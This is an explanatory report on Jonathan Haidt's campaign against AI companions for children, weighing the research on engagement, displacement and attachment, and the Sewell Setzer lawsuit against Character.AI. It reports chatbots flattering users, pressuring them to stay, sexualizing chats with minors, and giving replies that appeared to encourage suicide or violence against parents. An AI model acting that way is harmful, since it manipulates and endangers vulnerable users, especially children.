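# Jonathan Haidt's warnings about AI companions and children

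## How Haidt moved from smartphones to AI companions

Jonathan Haidt is an American social psychologist best known for arguing that smartphones and social media have damaged the mental health of people born after 1995. Since 2025 he has extended this argument to AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. He tells parents not to give their children any. He argues partly from a view of how children develop and partly from a rule about who must prove that a product is safe before children get it.

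Haidt teaches at New York University's Stern School of Business. He told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he had worked on moral and then political psychology until 2015, when he began to notice how anxious and depressed the new students were. His closest collaborator on the subject is Zach Rausch. The newsletter directory Reletter lists Rausch as lead researcher for Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* (2024), managing director of the Tech and Society Lab at NYU Stern, and editor of the newsletter *After Babel*.

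Most of the AI warnings have appeared in After Babel, a free newsletter. As Haidt explains in *About the After Babel Substack*, the name comes from the biblical story of Babel, his metaphor for the fragmentation that set in during the 2010s. He writes some posts alone and some with Rausch. Guests write many of the others, often with a joint introduction by Haidt and Rausch, so not every claim in the newsletter is Haidt's.

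Haidt's warning about AI companions builds on the thesis of *The Anxious Generation*. He argues that children used to grow up playing together in person, but that in the early 2010s their social life moved onto smartphones and social media. He calls the result a phone-based childhood and holds it largely responsible for the rise in adolescent anxiety and depression that began around 2012. He also blames parents' growing reluctance, since the 1990s, to let children play unsupervised. Fortune (2025) lists his four rules: no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, phone-free schools, and far more independence and free play. Haidt has since made stronger claims, telling a symposium on youth well-being that the change had caused a "global destruction of human flourishing" (Fortune, 2025). In *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Haidt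 and Rausch (2026) argue that the harm is large enough to show up across whole populations, a claim other researchers dispute.

### What an AI companion is

Some companies build chatbots for companionship. Character.AI lets users talk with invented characters, and Replika offers a single artificial friend who stays with the user over time. ChatGPT, by contrast, is a general-purpose assistant for homework, computer code, recipes and much else. In *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts*, Mandy McLean says companion apps differ by design because they simulate a relationship and their bots "express affection and adapt to emotional cues over time". Toys can be companions too. Franz and Linn, in *AI Under 6*, describe a plush toy rocket with the same technology inside, and quote a beta tester whose son was already calling it "my friend".

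In *Artificial Intimacy*, Lerman and Chu go back to ELIZA, a program from the mid-1960s that turned users' statements into simple questions and still drew surprisingly emotional responses. Today's companions run on large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text. Developers then tune the model by rewarding replies that human raters prefer, which pushes it towards answers that people find pleasant and affirming.

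General-purpose chatbots go through the same kind of tuning, and people also use them as companions, so the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. McLean herself quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that young people especially use ChatGPT as "a therapist, a life coach". When OpenAI introduced teen accounts in August 2026, it barred romantic chats and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user, according to ABC News' *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026). The rule suggests that some teenagers use ChatGPT for more than homework. Haidt and Rausch don't keep to the distinction either. In After Babel's *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions*, a post of November 2025, the only conversation they quote as an example of dangerous advice took place on ChatGPT. An AI companion is therefore best understood as any chatbot that acts as a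 friend, partner or confidant, whether its maker or its user gave it that role.

The loose boundary between chatbots and companions matters most when surveys count users. The figure that recurs throughout the debate comes from a nationally representative 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's media use. As McLean reports it, 72% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion and over half used one regularly. Nearly a third found talking with an AI at least as satisfying as talking with a person, including 10% who found it more satisfying. Nonalgorithmic's *Who our children talk to at night* (2026) reports that in a newer Common Sense Media survey, nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used an AI chatbot or companion, and nearly three in four had done so by age 13, the minimum age on most of the popular apps.

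These figures do not form a trend, because they count different things. "Chatbot or companion" includes a ten-year-old who once asked ChatGPT about fractions. The 72% is the share of teenagers who had used a "companion" at least once, and Haidt and Rausch repeat it without the survey's definition of that term. If ChatGPT qualifies when a teenager confides in it, the figure includes a good deal of ordinary chatbot use. If only purpose-built apps qualify, the figure is startlingly high for such new products.

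The numbers are much smaller for specific purposes. About one in eight American teenagers turned to chatbots for emotional support, according to a Pew Research Center survey that Herbert Lin cites in a New York Times essay reproduced by Currier (2026). Nonalgorithmic reports that the JED Foundation, a youth mental health organization, surveyed middle and high school students and found that 12% used AI for friendship or companionship. Yet 57% of the same students used it when they felt sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. So trying a chatbot is now normal for an American teenager, and using one in a bad mood is common, but far fewer would call it friendship. Haidt's warning applies most directly to this smaller group, which he expects to grow.

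### AI as an accelerant of social media

Haidt's first extended treatment of AI was a 2023 Atlantic essay, *AI Is About to Make Social Media (Much) More Toxic*, written with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. It had little to do with chatbots as friends. Schmidt had read an early version of Haidt's 2022 Atlantic essay on social media and American democracy, and the two met for lunch in New York that October. Haidt summarized their points of agreement in *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy*.

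They saw four threats from AI. It would fill public conversation with garbage, give companies, criminals and foreign agents personalized "super-influencers" to manipulate people, and strengthen authoritarian governments while weakening divided democracies. It would also make social media "much more addictive for children", which would speed up what Haidt calls the epidemic of teenage mental illness. In this last threat, the danger to children still comes from the feed, which AI makes harder to leave. In a passage from *The Anxious Generation* quoted in Mind Matters' *Haidt on AI* (2024), Haidt likewise describes how companies use AI to choose what appears in a user's feed, and how the software can pick up on wishes the user may not be aware of.

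To address these problems, Haidt and Schmidt wanted platforms to authenticate every user, including bots, mark AI-generated audio and images, and open their data to users, officials and researchers. They also wanted the law to make clear that platforms can sometimes be liable for what they promote. Most of these proposals were meant to help people trust what they encounter online. Only one dealt specifically with children: raising the age of "internet adulthood" to 16 and enforcing it.

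Haidt closed his summary by recalling that social media had spread "like wildfire" with almost no regulation or liability, and he urged readers not to make the same mistake with generative AI. In 2025 he applied that lesson to AI companions.

### Companions as the "next wave"

Haidt's shift toward AI was visible by the spring of 2025. Hot Air (2025), a conservative blog, noted that he had reported good news about parents and phones in The Free Press but worried that AI would disrupt childhood further. He expanded on this worry in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. In August, After Babel began a series on AI companions. Haidt and Rausch introduced it as a look at the "next wave" and chose the contributors, but wrote none of the five essays themselves.

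McLean's piece came first, on August 6. McLean, an AI developer and former high school teacher with a doctorate in education, argues that people who already hand tasks to chatbots are starting to turn to them for the comfort and understanding they used to seek from each other. She calls this emotional offloading. *Artificial Intimacy* followed on August 14, written by Kristina Lerman, a professor of informatics at Indiana University, and Minh Duc Chu, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California. They had analysed more than 30,000 snippets of companion conversations that users had posted on Reddit, and found that the bots mirror a user's mood, including when the user turns cruel.

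On August 20, the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein argued in *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media* that the lawsuits and regulation campaigners had used against social media could force AI companies to adopt safer designs if campaigners acted quickly. Casey Mock's *Meta's AI Companion Policy Is Outrageous* followed two days later. It responded to a Reuters investigation that had obtained internal Meta documents permitting chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The last piece, on August 26, was Sherry Turkle's preface to the tenth-anniversary edition of her book *Reclaiming Conversation*. Turkle, who has studied people's attachments to computers for decades, argues that someone who lets an AI write a love letter loses a chance to find out what they feel.

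The series offers uneven evidence about children. McLean, Lerman and Chu present data on AI companions, but most of it comes from adults or anonymous Reddit users. Bernstein writes about legal strategy, Mock about one company's rules, and Turkle about intimacy at any age.

In their joint introduction to McLean, Haidt and Rausch wrote that "we don't yet know how these social AI companions will shape emotional development", though they were sure that the industry could not be trusted. In another joint introduction a week later, they tied companions to *The Anxious Generation*. They wrote that life had been moving from the real world to the virtual one since the 1980s, drawing in boys especially, and that relationships with chatbots were a "quantum leap in intensity". They called artificial intimacy a likely "turning point for humanity", but they left open whether AI friends would rescue lonely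 teenagers or make them more solitary, and whether these relationships would teach social skills or warp them.

By November 24, Haidt and Rausch had answered those questions in *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions*. After Babel credits the post to both men, although it speaks of "my message to parents". The post tells readers not to buy companions or AI toys, and says "we can be confident" that chatbots will replace human relationships rather than add to them. No study published in those three months had settled the point. In a footnote, Haidt and Rausch call the research literature "still very sparse", report that several short-term studies found benefits such as reduced loneliness, and say that no study has shown lasting effects. Their confidence seems to come from what they believe happened with social media and from that year's lawsuits and leaked documents.

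After Babel took up new subjects besides companions. In *What's Worrying Jonathan Haidt Now?*, Newport reviewed what the newsletter had published since the book and picked out three concerns: online gambling, multiplayer video games and chatbots.

### The warning in 2026

Haidt's language grew more urgent in January, when he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that children would from now on grow up "with chatbots as their best friends" and would not learn the skills of human interaction. He said the world had "maybe one year" to respond, not ten. He also feared that AI would take meaningful work from the young and, by writing their essays and summarizing their books, spare children the hard tasks they need to do thousands of times.

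In April, Haidt gave a TED talk, which After Babel later published as *Why You Should Be a Techno-Skeptic*. He presented AI companions as the latest step after social media companies had taken over children's social lives and education technology companies had taken over their schools. Now, he said, AI companies "are coming for their relationships". In June, Haidt and Rausch described AI as part of a longer history of "limbic capitalism", the historian David Courtwright's term for industries that profit by driving people to overconsume whatever rewards the brain. They predicted that AI would supercharge it as companies scrambled to repay their investors.

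At the end of October Haidt discussed AI and parenting with Abby McCloskey on a Brookings Institution podcast. Brookings' *Parenting in an AI revolution* (2026) describes him as seeing AI as "the largest disrupter of childhood yet". The wording is Brookings's, but it shows how far his view had moved since 2023, when he saw AI as something that would make social media worse. After Babel has still mostly covered smartphones and social media. None of the five newest issues that Reletter listed in November 2026 has AI companions in its title, and the latest is about parental consent for social media accounts.

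Haidt wants to keep minors away from any AI that conveys that it understands them or cares about them, though he says AI therapists could have a role "someday" if years of testing come first. He does not object to AI as such. At Davos he accepted that it will help adults do things more easily, and said he tries not to attack "tech" in general because it does "so many wonderful things". In the TED talk he said his own children had learned a lot from Khan Academy, the online tutoring service.

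## How companions are said to harm a child's development

Haidt's case against AI companions rests on five claims. Companies profit when children keep talking, so they build bots that flatter and are hard to leave. Children then give the bots time and closeness that would otherwise go to other people. With less human contact, they get less practice at being patient or making up after a quarrel. A very young child may bond with a talking toy in place of a busy parent. Finally, if machines meet everyone's needs, people stop mattering to one another. Haidt makes some of these claims himself and leaves others mainly to After Babel's guest authors. Most of the evidence comes from adults.

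### Engagement

Soon after its launch, Character.AI reported that an average visit lasted about 29 minutes, and that users who sent a first message spent more than two hours on the platform. McLean cites these figures to explain how companion companies make money. Most of the apps are free at first, but subscribers get faster replies, fewer limits and a companion that remembers more. McLean argues that users find these upgrades harder to refuse as they grow attached, because delays and memory lapses become more frustrating. Longer conversations also give the companies more personal data for training or advertising.

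The incentive differs a little from that of social media, where every extra minute can carry another advertisement. A company that charges a flat monthly fee needs customers to stay subscribed, but each additional reply adds to its computing costs. It therefore has good reason to make users attached, which is McLean's main worry, and less reason to keep them up all night.

McLean also tried Character.AI herself. The first character the app recommended, Noah, turned romantic after she had typed very little, and when she said she had to go meet friends, he "tightened his grip". She was able to have the same chat from an account registered to a 13-year-old. Her test doesn't show how often children have such chats.

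In After Babel, Haidt and Rausch write that engagement is "still the business model" and point to Meta's internal rules on romantic chats with children. The rules included sample replies that Meta considered acceptable, such as a bot admiring the body of a shirtless eight-year-old and a bot acting out a bedroom scene with a user who had mentioned being in high school. The document is strong evidence of what a large company was willing to let its bots say to children. It does not show why Meta allowed these replies, so the connection to engagement is Haidt and Rausch's inference.

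The best-known evidence that companions flatter comes from *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025), the research behind Lerman and Chu's essay. The researchers used software to classify the emotions in each message of the Reddit chats, which dated from 2022 and 2023. The bots mirrored the user's mood and consistently gave affirming replies. But the chats were typically only about five turns long, and users had chosen which ones to post, in communities that often treat shocking exchanges as entertainment. The researchers also had no record of users' ages. They inferred from the other forums these users visited that they were disproportionately young and male.

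In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a warmer design holds people longer. They asked 981 adults, with an average age of about 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to open-ended, personal or impersonal topics. People with the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text. But after the researchers adjusted for time spent, the expressive-voice group was less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group, although the advantage of voice faded with heavy use.

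Haidt and Rausch cite research on Reddit posts in which teenagers describe escalating chatbot use, withdrawal, relapse, lost sleep and strained relationships. These accounts come directly from minors, but teenagers who use a chatbot without trouble have little reason to post about it.

### Displacement

McLean's idea of emotional offloading suggests how a chatbot could displace people without taking up much time. A teenager who tells a chatbot about a bad day may no longer feel the need to tell a friend. The friends might still meet as often but confide in each other less. Displacement can therefore mean less time with people or less closeness to them, and a study that measures only one cannot show whether the other has changed.

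Haidt and Rausch confidently predict displacement, but their footnote on the research singles out only one study. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, with a coefficient of −0.48, where zero would mean no link. The association was stronger among people who used it intensively for companionship or disclosed a lot about themselves. However, heavier use overall was associated with higher well-being.

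The survey cannot show that companions displaced friends or relatives, because the researchers questioned people only once. People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to seek companionship from a bot, so loneliness may have come first. Haidt and Rausch also write that the harm is concentrated among people with small social networks, but in the current version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report no evidence that companionship use changed the link between network size and well-being.

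McLean relies instead on the four-week ChatGPT trial. She describes it as a randomized trial that found heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Fang and colleagues did find these associations, but they randomized the type of chat, not the amount. Participants decided how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, and lonelier people may simply have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether chatting caused the small overall drop in socializing. People randomly assigned to discuss personal topics became slightly lonelier than those assigned to choose their own, but also less dependent on the chatbot.

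Better evidence for displacement appeared ten months after Haidt and Rausch's post. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. People one standard deviation higher in intensity of use spent 0.17 of a standard deviation less time with others in person. The indirect link between intensity of use and lower well-being, through less time with others, was only about 0.02 of a standard deviation.

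These results fit Haidt's prediction but don't establish it. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not check whether it had fallen. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. Nearly 63% of the original participants were missing from the follow-up, and heavier users were especially likely to drop out. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but it cannot remove every bias. Of those who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots altogether, so companions are not always hard to leave.

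Other adults report that companions brought them closer to people. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who used Replika. McLean writes that 8% said Replika had displaced their relationships, compared with 13% "among those in crisis". That 13% is about four people, because the group in crisis was the 30 students who had said, without being asked, that Replika stopped them from attempting suicide.

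McLean leaves out the students who said that Replika had increased their contact with other people. They made up 37% of those 30 students and 23% of the rest of the sample, where 8% reported less contact and 69% reported neither. In both groups, roughly three times as many students reported more human contact as reported less. These figures rely on the students' own recollections, though, and people who still like an app may be more willing to fill in a survey about it.

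Haidt and Rausch discount studies that found benefits, saying the researchers compared AI with watching YouTube or being alone, not with real human interaction. But at least one experiment, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), did include a human partner. Harvard Business School researchers had adults chat by text for 15 minutes with either an AI or a stranger, while others watched YouTube or did nothing. Loneliness fell by about seven points on the researchers' scale among the 54 people who talked to an AI, and by about the same amount among the 46 who talked to a person. Watching YouTube had no significant effect.

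The experiment only partly answers the objection, because a text chat with a stranger is a much lower standard than an evening with a friend. The researchers also ran a week-long version with daily sessions, in which loneliness dropped after every session but declined no faster over the week than in a group without the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites one longer study, in which college students who used a wellness companion for six weeks had better well-being than students without it.

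The most direct evidence on displacement in minors comes from England. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a University of Oxford analysis of an early 2025 survey of 24,132 students, mostly aged 11 to 18. Only 2.7% (662 students) had used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the past year, and 92.1% of those users had also received help from somewhere else, such as friends, family or health services. This looks more like an addition to human support than a replacement for it. But 63.2% of the chatbot users still wanted more support, and students facing greater hardship were more likely to be among them. The survey did not measure whether students confided in friends less than before.

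Companion apps also seem to reach fewer children than the usual figures suggest. In early 2026, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 and asked about assistants and companions separately. The survey, *Talking to machines*, found that 78% had used an assistant but only 8% had used a companion. There are some signs that children turn to a chatbot before an adult. La Mirada Lamplighter (2026) reports that in a Common Sense Media survey, 12% of young people would ask a chatbot about their health or body before a trusted adult, rising to 27% among daily users.

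These studies support a narrower claim than Haidt and Rausch's. Adults who use companions heavily tend to spend less time with other people, and the companions may be part of the reason. Haidt's prediction is about children who will grow up with companions from an early age, and surveys of today's teenagers neither rule it out nor justify confidence in it.

### Lost practice

Friends get bored, take offence and want a turn to talk. McLean argues that people learn empathy and how to resolve conflicts by dealing with such difficulties. Teenagers who practise on a companion may instead learn that connection is instant and always on their terms. Lerman and Chu similarly ask how young people will learn to handle rejection if their bots never say no.

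Haidt shares this concern, but others have developed it more fully. In his April 2025 interview with Ezra Klein, Klein spoke about the value of friction in relationships, and Haidt answered with the writer Andy Crouch's idea of technology as magic, which gives people results without effort. In his TED talk, Haidt emphasized the body more, saying that people bond by eating together, laughing, touching and moving in step, even if only by walking side by side. Even a demanding chatbot friend could therefore deprive a child of much of what friendship involves.

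The evidence that easy digital rewards make people less patient is indirect. McLean cites a study of 1,406 college students in six countries. Students who scored higher for smartphone addiction were more inclined to choose a quick reward over one that required effort. The study did not cover AI companions or children, and impatient students may be more likely to overuse their phones in the first place.

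Companions are not always as agreeable as the argument assumes, either. Two of the characters McLean tried insulted her, one for wearing thrift-store clothes. She considers this bad practice too, because it teaches teenagers to accept cruelty or confuses them about boundaries. Even so, a user can end a quarrel with a bot by closing the app, without having to apologize or face a friend at school the next day.

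The same Common Sense Media survey, which covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 according to the San Mateo Daily Journal, found that 40% of those who used AI had practised conversations or social skills with it. A shy child might try out an apology on a chatbot before making it in person. Some of the adult students in the Replika survey thought such practice had helped, and one told Maples and colleagues of having learned "to be more empathetic and human".

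None of the studies McLean cites measures whether companions make children worse at handling disagreement. To find out, researchers would need to follow children for months and observe how they get on with their friends. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) ran a much more limited experiment, in which 284 children aged 11 to 15, each paired with a parent, read two matched chatbot transcripts. It studied how a bot's conversational style affects emotional reliance. Reading a transcript may show what appeals to a child, but not how months of use would change the child's social skills. The claim about lost practice remains a plausible inference from how people are thought to learn.

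### Attachment

Haidt warns that dolls and teddy bears with chatbots inside could weaken younger children's bonds with their parents. Developmental psychologists describe an attachment system, a child's tendency to bond with whoever reliably responds to them. Haidt points out that parents are often busy, while a chatbot is always available to offer comfort, so the child's attachment system "may well imprint or focus on the chatbot".

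Chatbots can imitate some of the behaviour that helps people bond. Lerman and Chu found emotional mirroring throughout their Reddit sample, and they note that it also helps infants bond with their caregivers. But Chu and colleagues say in their research paper that it remains untested whether an AI can reliably set off the same process. The conversations they studied came from people old enough to post on Reddit, so the sample is a poor guide to how a toddler would respond to a talking toy.

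At a Finnish workshop in 2025, many children aged 10 to 12 described AI as a friend and said they felt attached to it, according to the University of Oulu's *Does your child have a friend who is an AI?*. These findings are preliminary, and a child that age can feel attached to a chatbot, as to a pet or a fictional character, without loving a parent any less.

SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment at Uppsala University in Sweden, in which Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two colleagues tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. Each child heard 21 questions and chose whether to ask a parent, who was waiting in a nearby room with a phone, or ChatGPT's voice mode. Only the chosen source answered. Seven questions were factual, seven were about the child's own life, and seven were about other people's feelings or behaviour, such as why someone might keep looking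 at you without speaking.

The researchers scored each set of questions from −7, for always choosing the parent, to +7, for always choosing ChatGPT. The six-year-olds averaged 2.23 on questions about facts, and the eight-year-olds 2.09. They averaged 2.74 and 2.83 on questions about other people, choosing ChatGPT for roughly five of the seven. They preferred their parents for questions about their own lives, averaging −2.60 and −4.26. One child explained that the AI knew more about everything, "but my mom knows more about me".

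The preference of children in the Swedish study for asking a machine about facts fits earlier findings. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026) reports that by age seven, children say they would rather get facts from a smart device than from a parent, teacher or friend. The Swedish children's willingness to ask ChatGPT about people matters more to Haidt's concerns, because it suggests that a chatbot could shape how children learn to understand others. But the sample was small and came from one city, and the children had just spent about five minutes getting to know the AI, so novelty may have influenced their choices.

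The Uppsala experiment also measured whom children trust for answers, which is different from attachment. Attachment shows in whom a child runs to when hurt or frightened, which the experiment did not test. If anything, the results suggest that children still saw their parents as the people who knew them best, since they strongly preferred their parents on personal questions, and the eight-year-olds did so more. Haidt's warning about toys applies an established theory to a new object, and the results neither confirm nor refute it.

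### Mattering

In his TED talk, Haidt supposes for the sake of argument that AI companies can provide excellent friends and romantic partners. People would then no longer have to depend on one another. He thinks this would make them unhappy, because it would mean that "nobody depends on us" and "we are not important to anyone".

Unlike the others, this argument doesn't depend on companions being manipulative or bad at their job. Evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness does not refute it, since a person can feel less lonely and still not be needed. A better companion might even make the problem worse, because when a teenager takes every worry to a chatbot, her best friend loses the chance to help. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that when people turn to AI companions, those around them may lose company and support too, but they did not measure this.

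The argument still depends on companions displacing friends, because a teenager who talks to a chatbot and also keeps her friends will still have people who need her. Haidt cites no study in the talk showing that companions make people feel less important to others. His claim that people need to be needed rests more on his view of humans as an "ultrasocial" species than on findings about children.

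Companions can also appear to need their users. In one conversation that the Harvard researchers collected for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a bot wrote "But I need you", and the user replied, "No one's ever needed me." Zhang and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that some Replika users have come to believe their chatbot has emotional needs that they have a duty to meet. Haidt assumes that people with artificial friends will notice that nobody depends on them, but some may instead feel needed by the machine and give it care that a friend or a younger brother could have used.

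## The death of Sewell Setzer and what the case can show

Most of the harms Haidt predicts would build up slowly over a childhood, but the lawsuits against chatbot companies describe children who came to serious harm within months. The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, who died by suicide on February 28, 2024, after a long attachment to a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. The two sides settled before trial, so no judge or jury decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

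### What happened

Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after his 14th birthday. He talked mainly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025), which draws on Garcia's complaint, describes many of the chats as romantic or sexual. Sewell often wrote under invented names, such as Aegon and Daenero, as role-players do.

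Garcia says that Sewell changed over those months. He quit the junior varsity basketball team, spent more time alone in his room and did worse at school. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist advised less time on social media, but neither the therapist nor his parents knew how much he used Character.AI. McLean writes that his parents had deliberately waited to let him use the internet and had warned him about predators, and that his mother thought the app was a game. Sewell was paying $9.99 a month for the premium version with a card meant for school snacks. He wrote in his journal that he and Dany both became depressed when apart.

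In February 2024 Setzer's parents took away his phone after he got into trouble at school. He found it some days later and wrote to the character minutes before his death.

Some of this is well documented. Garcia's lawyers filed screenshots of the chats, and the journal shows how attached Sewell felt. McLean reports that the App Store listed the app as suitable for ages 12 and up, and that the rating did not rise to 17 until months later. But Garcia's central claim, that the app caused his decline and death, remains an allegation. His troubles began after he started using the app, which fits her account but does not rule out other causes.

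Part of the record is also closed to the public. Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025) that Sewell had made other statements in his last minutes. Her lawyers had read them, but she could not, because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

### How the case enters Haidt's argument

McLean told Sewell's story at length in After Babel in August 2025. Haidt and Rausch do not mention Sewell in their introduction to her essay. In their own After Babel post that November, they refer to "AI horror stories and lawsuits involving teens" without naming any of the teenagers. Neither seems to have commented on Sewell's death elsewhere. The case therefore supports Haidt's argument indirectly. He published McLean's account, and he treats the lawsuits collectively as a warning of what will happen when chatbots reach younger children.

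Haidt and Rausch quote only one conversation, a young man's last exchange with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot described his readiness to die as "clarity". They don't name him, but he appears to be Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas whose parents sued OpenAI that month. If so, he was an adult using a general-purpose chatbot, which makes his case weaker evidence about children and companion apps. But the reply they quote is more clearly dangerous than the disputed lines in Sewell's chats.

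McLean also describes a lawsuit by two Texas families against Character.AI. One family said a chatbot had encouraged their autistic 17-year-old son to defy his parents and consider killing them, and that he had become isolated and violent. The other said their 11-year-old daughter had used the app since she was nine and had seen highly sexualized content. McLean calls such cases "tragic and relatively rare", but thinks they point to quieter and more common harms, such as dependency and withdrawal from friends. Rare disasters do not show that milder harms are widespread, so that claim needs separate evidence.

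### The disputed messages

Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* (September 2025) reads Sewell's chats the opposite way, arguing that the character tried to talk him out of suicide when the subject came up openly. The author is probably Christopher Ferguson, a Stetson University psychologist and Freethink contributor who has written a book criticizing the campaign against violent video games.

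In that exchange, the character asked Sewell whether he had been considering suicide. He said he was worried about a painful death, and it answered, "That's not a good reason not to go through with it." ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes this reply as appearing to normalize or even encourage his feelings. But the same reply included "You can't do that! Don't even consider that!" The Freethink author takes the disputed line to mean that Sewell had better reasons to live than a fear of pain.

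The longer text supports that reading and contradicts The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026), which reports that the character never tried to de-escalate. Even so, a fictional character begging a boy not to die is a poor substitute for help. Garcia told the Senate that the chatbot never told Sewell that it was not human or that he should talk to a person who could help him, and the Freethink essay does not contradict her.

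The last exchange is harder to interpret. Sewell asked what would happen if he came home to Dany right away, and the character replied, "Please do, my sweet king." Garcia believes it was urging him to die. The Freethink author suggests the software may have treated "home" as a literal place in the story they were acting out. A language model continuing a romance could easily produce that line without any reference to death. But a person who remembered the earlier conversation about suicide would have had good reason to ask Sewell what he meant. Whatever the most likely meaning of the words, a distressed 14-year-old may have understood them differently.

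The Freethink author doubts that Garcia could have proved her case, partly because similar lawsuits had failed. In 1985 the parents of a 19-year-old sued Ozzy Osbourne over his song "Suicide Solution". Other families later sued the band Judas Priest, the makers of the online game *EverQuest*, and Netflix over its series *13 Reasons Why*. These suits generally failed because courts treated the works as protected speech and the families struggled to show that a song, game or show had caused a death.

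The comparison shows how hard it is to prove in court what caused a suicide. It is less useful for judging how dangerous a chatbot is, because a record plays the same song to every listener, while Character.AI's software responded to Sewell individually for months and asked him about his suicidal thoughts.

### Faults in the product

Besides objecting to what the character wrote, Garcia argued that the company could have limited the app to adults, displayed clear warnings or made the characters seem less human. She also said that one character had posed as a licensed psychotherapist. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* focuses mainly on the human-like design and notes that the company advertised "AI that feels alive". The center is not neutral, since it advised Garcia's lawyers.

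The app also had no way to alert an adult when a child wrote about suicide. The Freethink author concedes this and says a lawyer might be able to argue that the omission was negligent. But many users act out emotional crises they aren't having, and the author warns that flagging every dramatic scene could waste emergency workers' time. This is a good objection to calling an ambulance automatically, but a weaker one to having the bot drop its character and offer a crisis line, or to notifying the parents of a 14-year-old.

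These faults would matter even if the last messages were innocent, and the age rating is the clearest example. McLean writes that the restrictions on Sewell's device did not block the app because it was rated 12 and up, so a higher rating might have kept it off his phone. Garcia said in her complaint that she would have stopped him from using the app if she had known about its dangers. At trial, she would still have had to persuade a jury that a safer product would have saved him.

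### What the courts decided

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to go forward. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they could support a legal claim, so Conway made no finding about what caused Sewell's death.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output because users have a right to receive speech. Conway agreed that Character.AI could invoke its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She also ruled that Garcia could bring product liability claims over defects in the app's design, such as the lack of age checks, but not over the ideas expressed in the chats. The distinction mattered because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care.

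The free-speech group FIRE calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The law professor Eric Goldman went further in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), arguing that words strung together are speech by definition and that nobody can discuss such an app's defects without discussing its output. He expected the defendants to contest the judge's position on speech again later in the case.

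JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the companies agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, and that they also agreed to settle related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Garcia formally dropped her case on October 15, and the Texas case ended six days later. Neither can be filed again. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the court docket. A settlement is weak evidence of who would have won, because a company may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

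In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, written for an app maker, Moen (2026) searched federal dockets and the websites of state attorneys general and found that, as of October 25, 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and at least six other states followed on October 14, but no court had ruled on those suits. Families are still filing suits too. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes one by a North Carolina couple who say that Google's Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, drew their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession".

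### Character.AI after the lawsuits

Character.AI changed its service for minors while the lawsuits were under way. It first gave users under 18 a separate model with limits on sensitive content and began notifying them when they had spent more than an hour on the platform. McLean's 2025 test with a 13-year-old's account found large gaps in these measures. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) reports that the company later introduced a two-hour daily cap for users under 18 and a ban on open-ended chats, the kind Sewell had been having.

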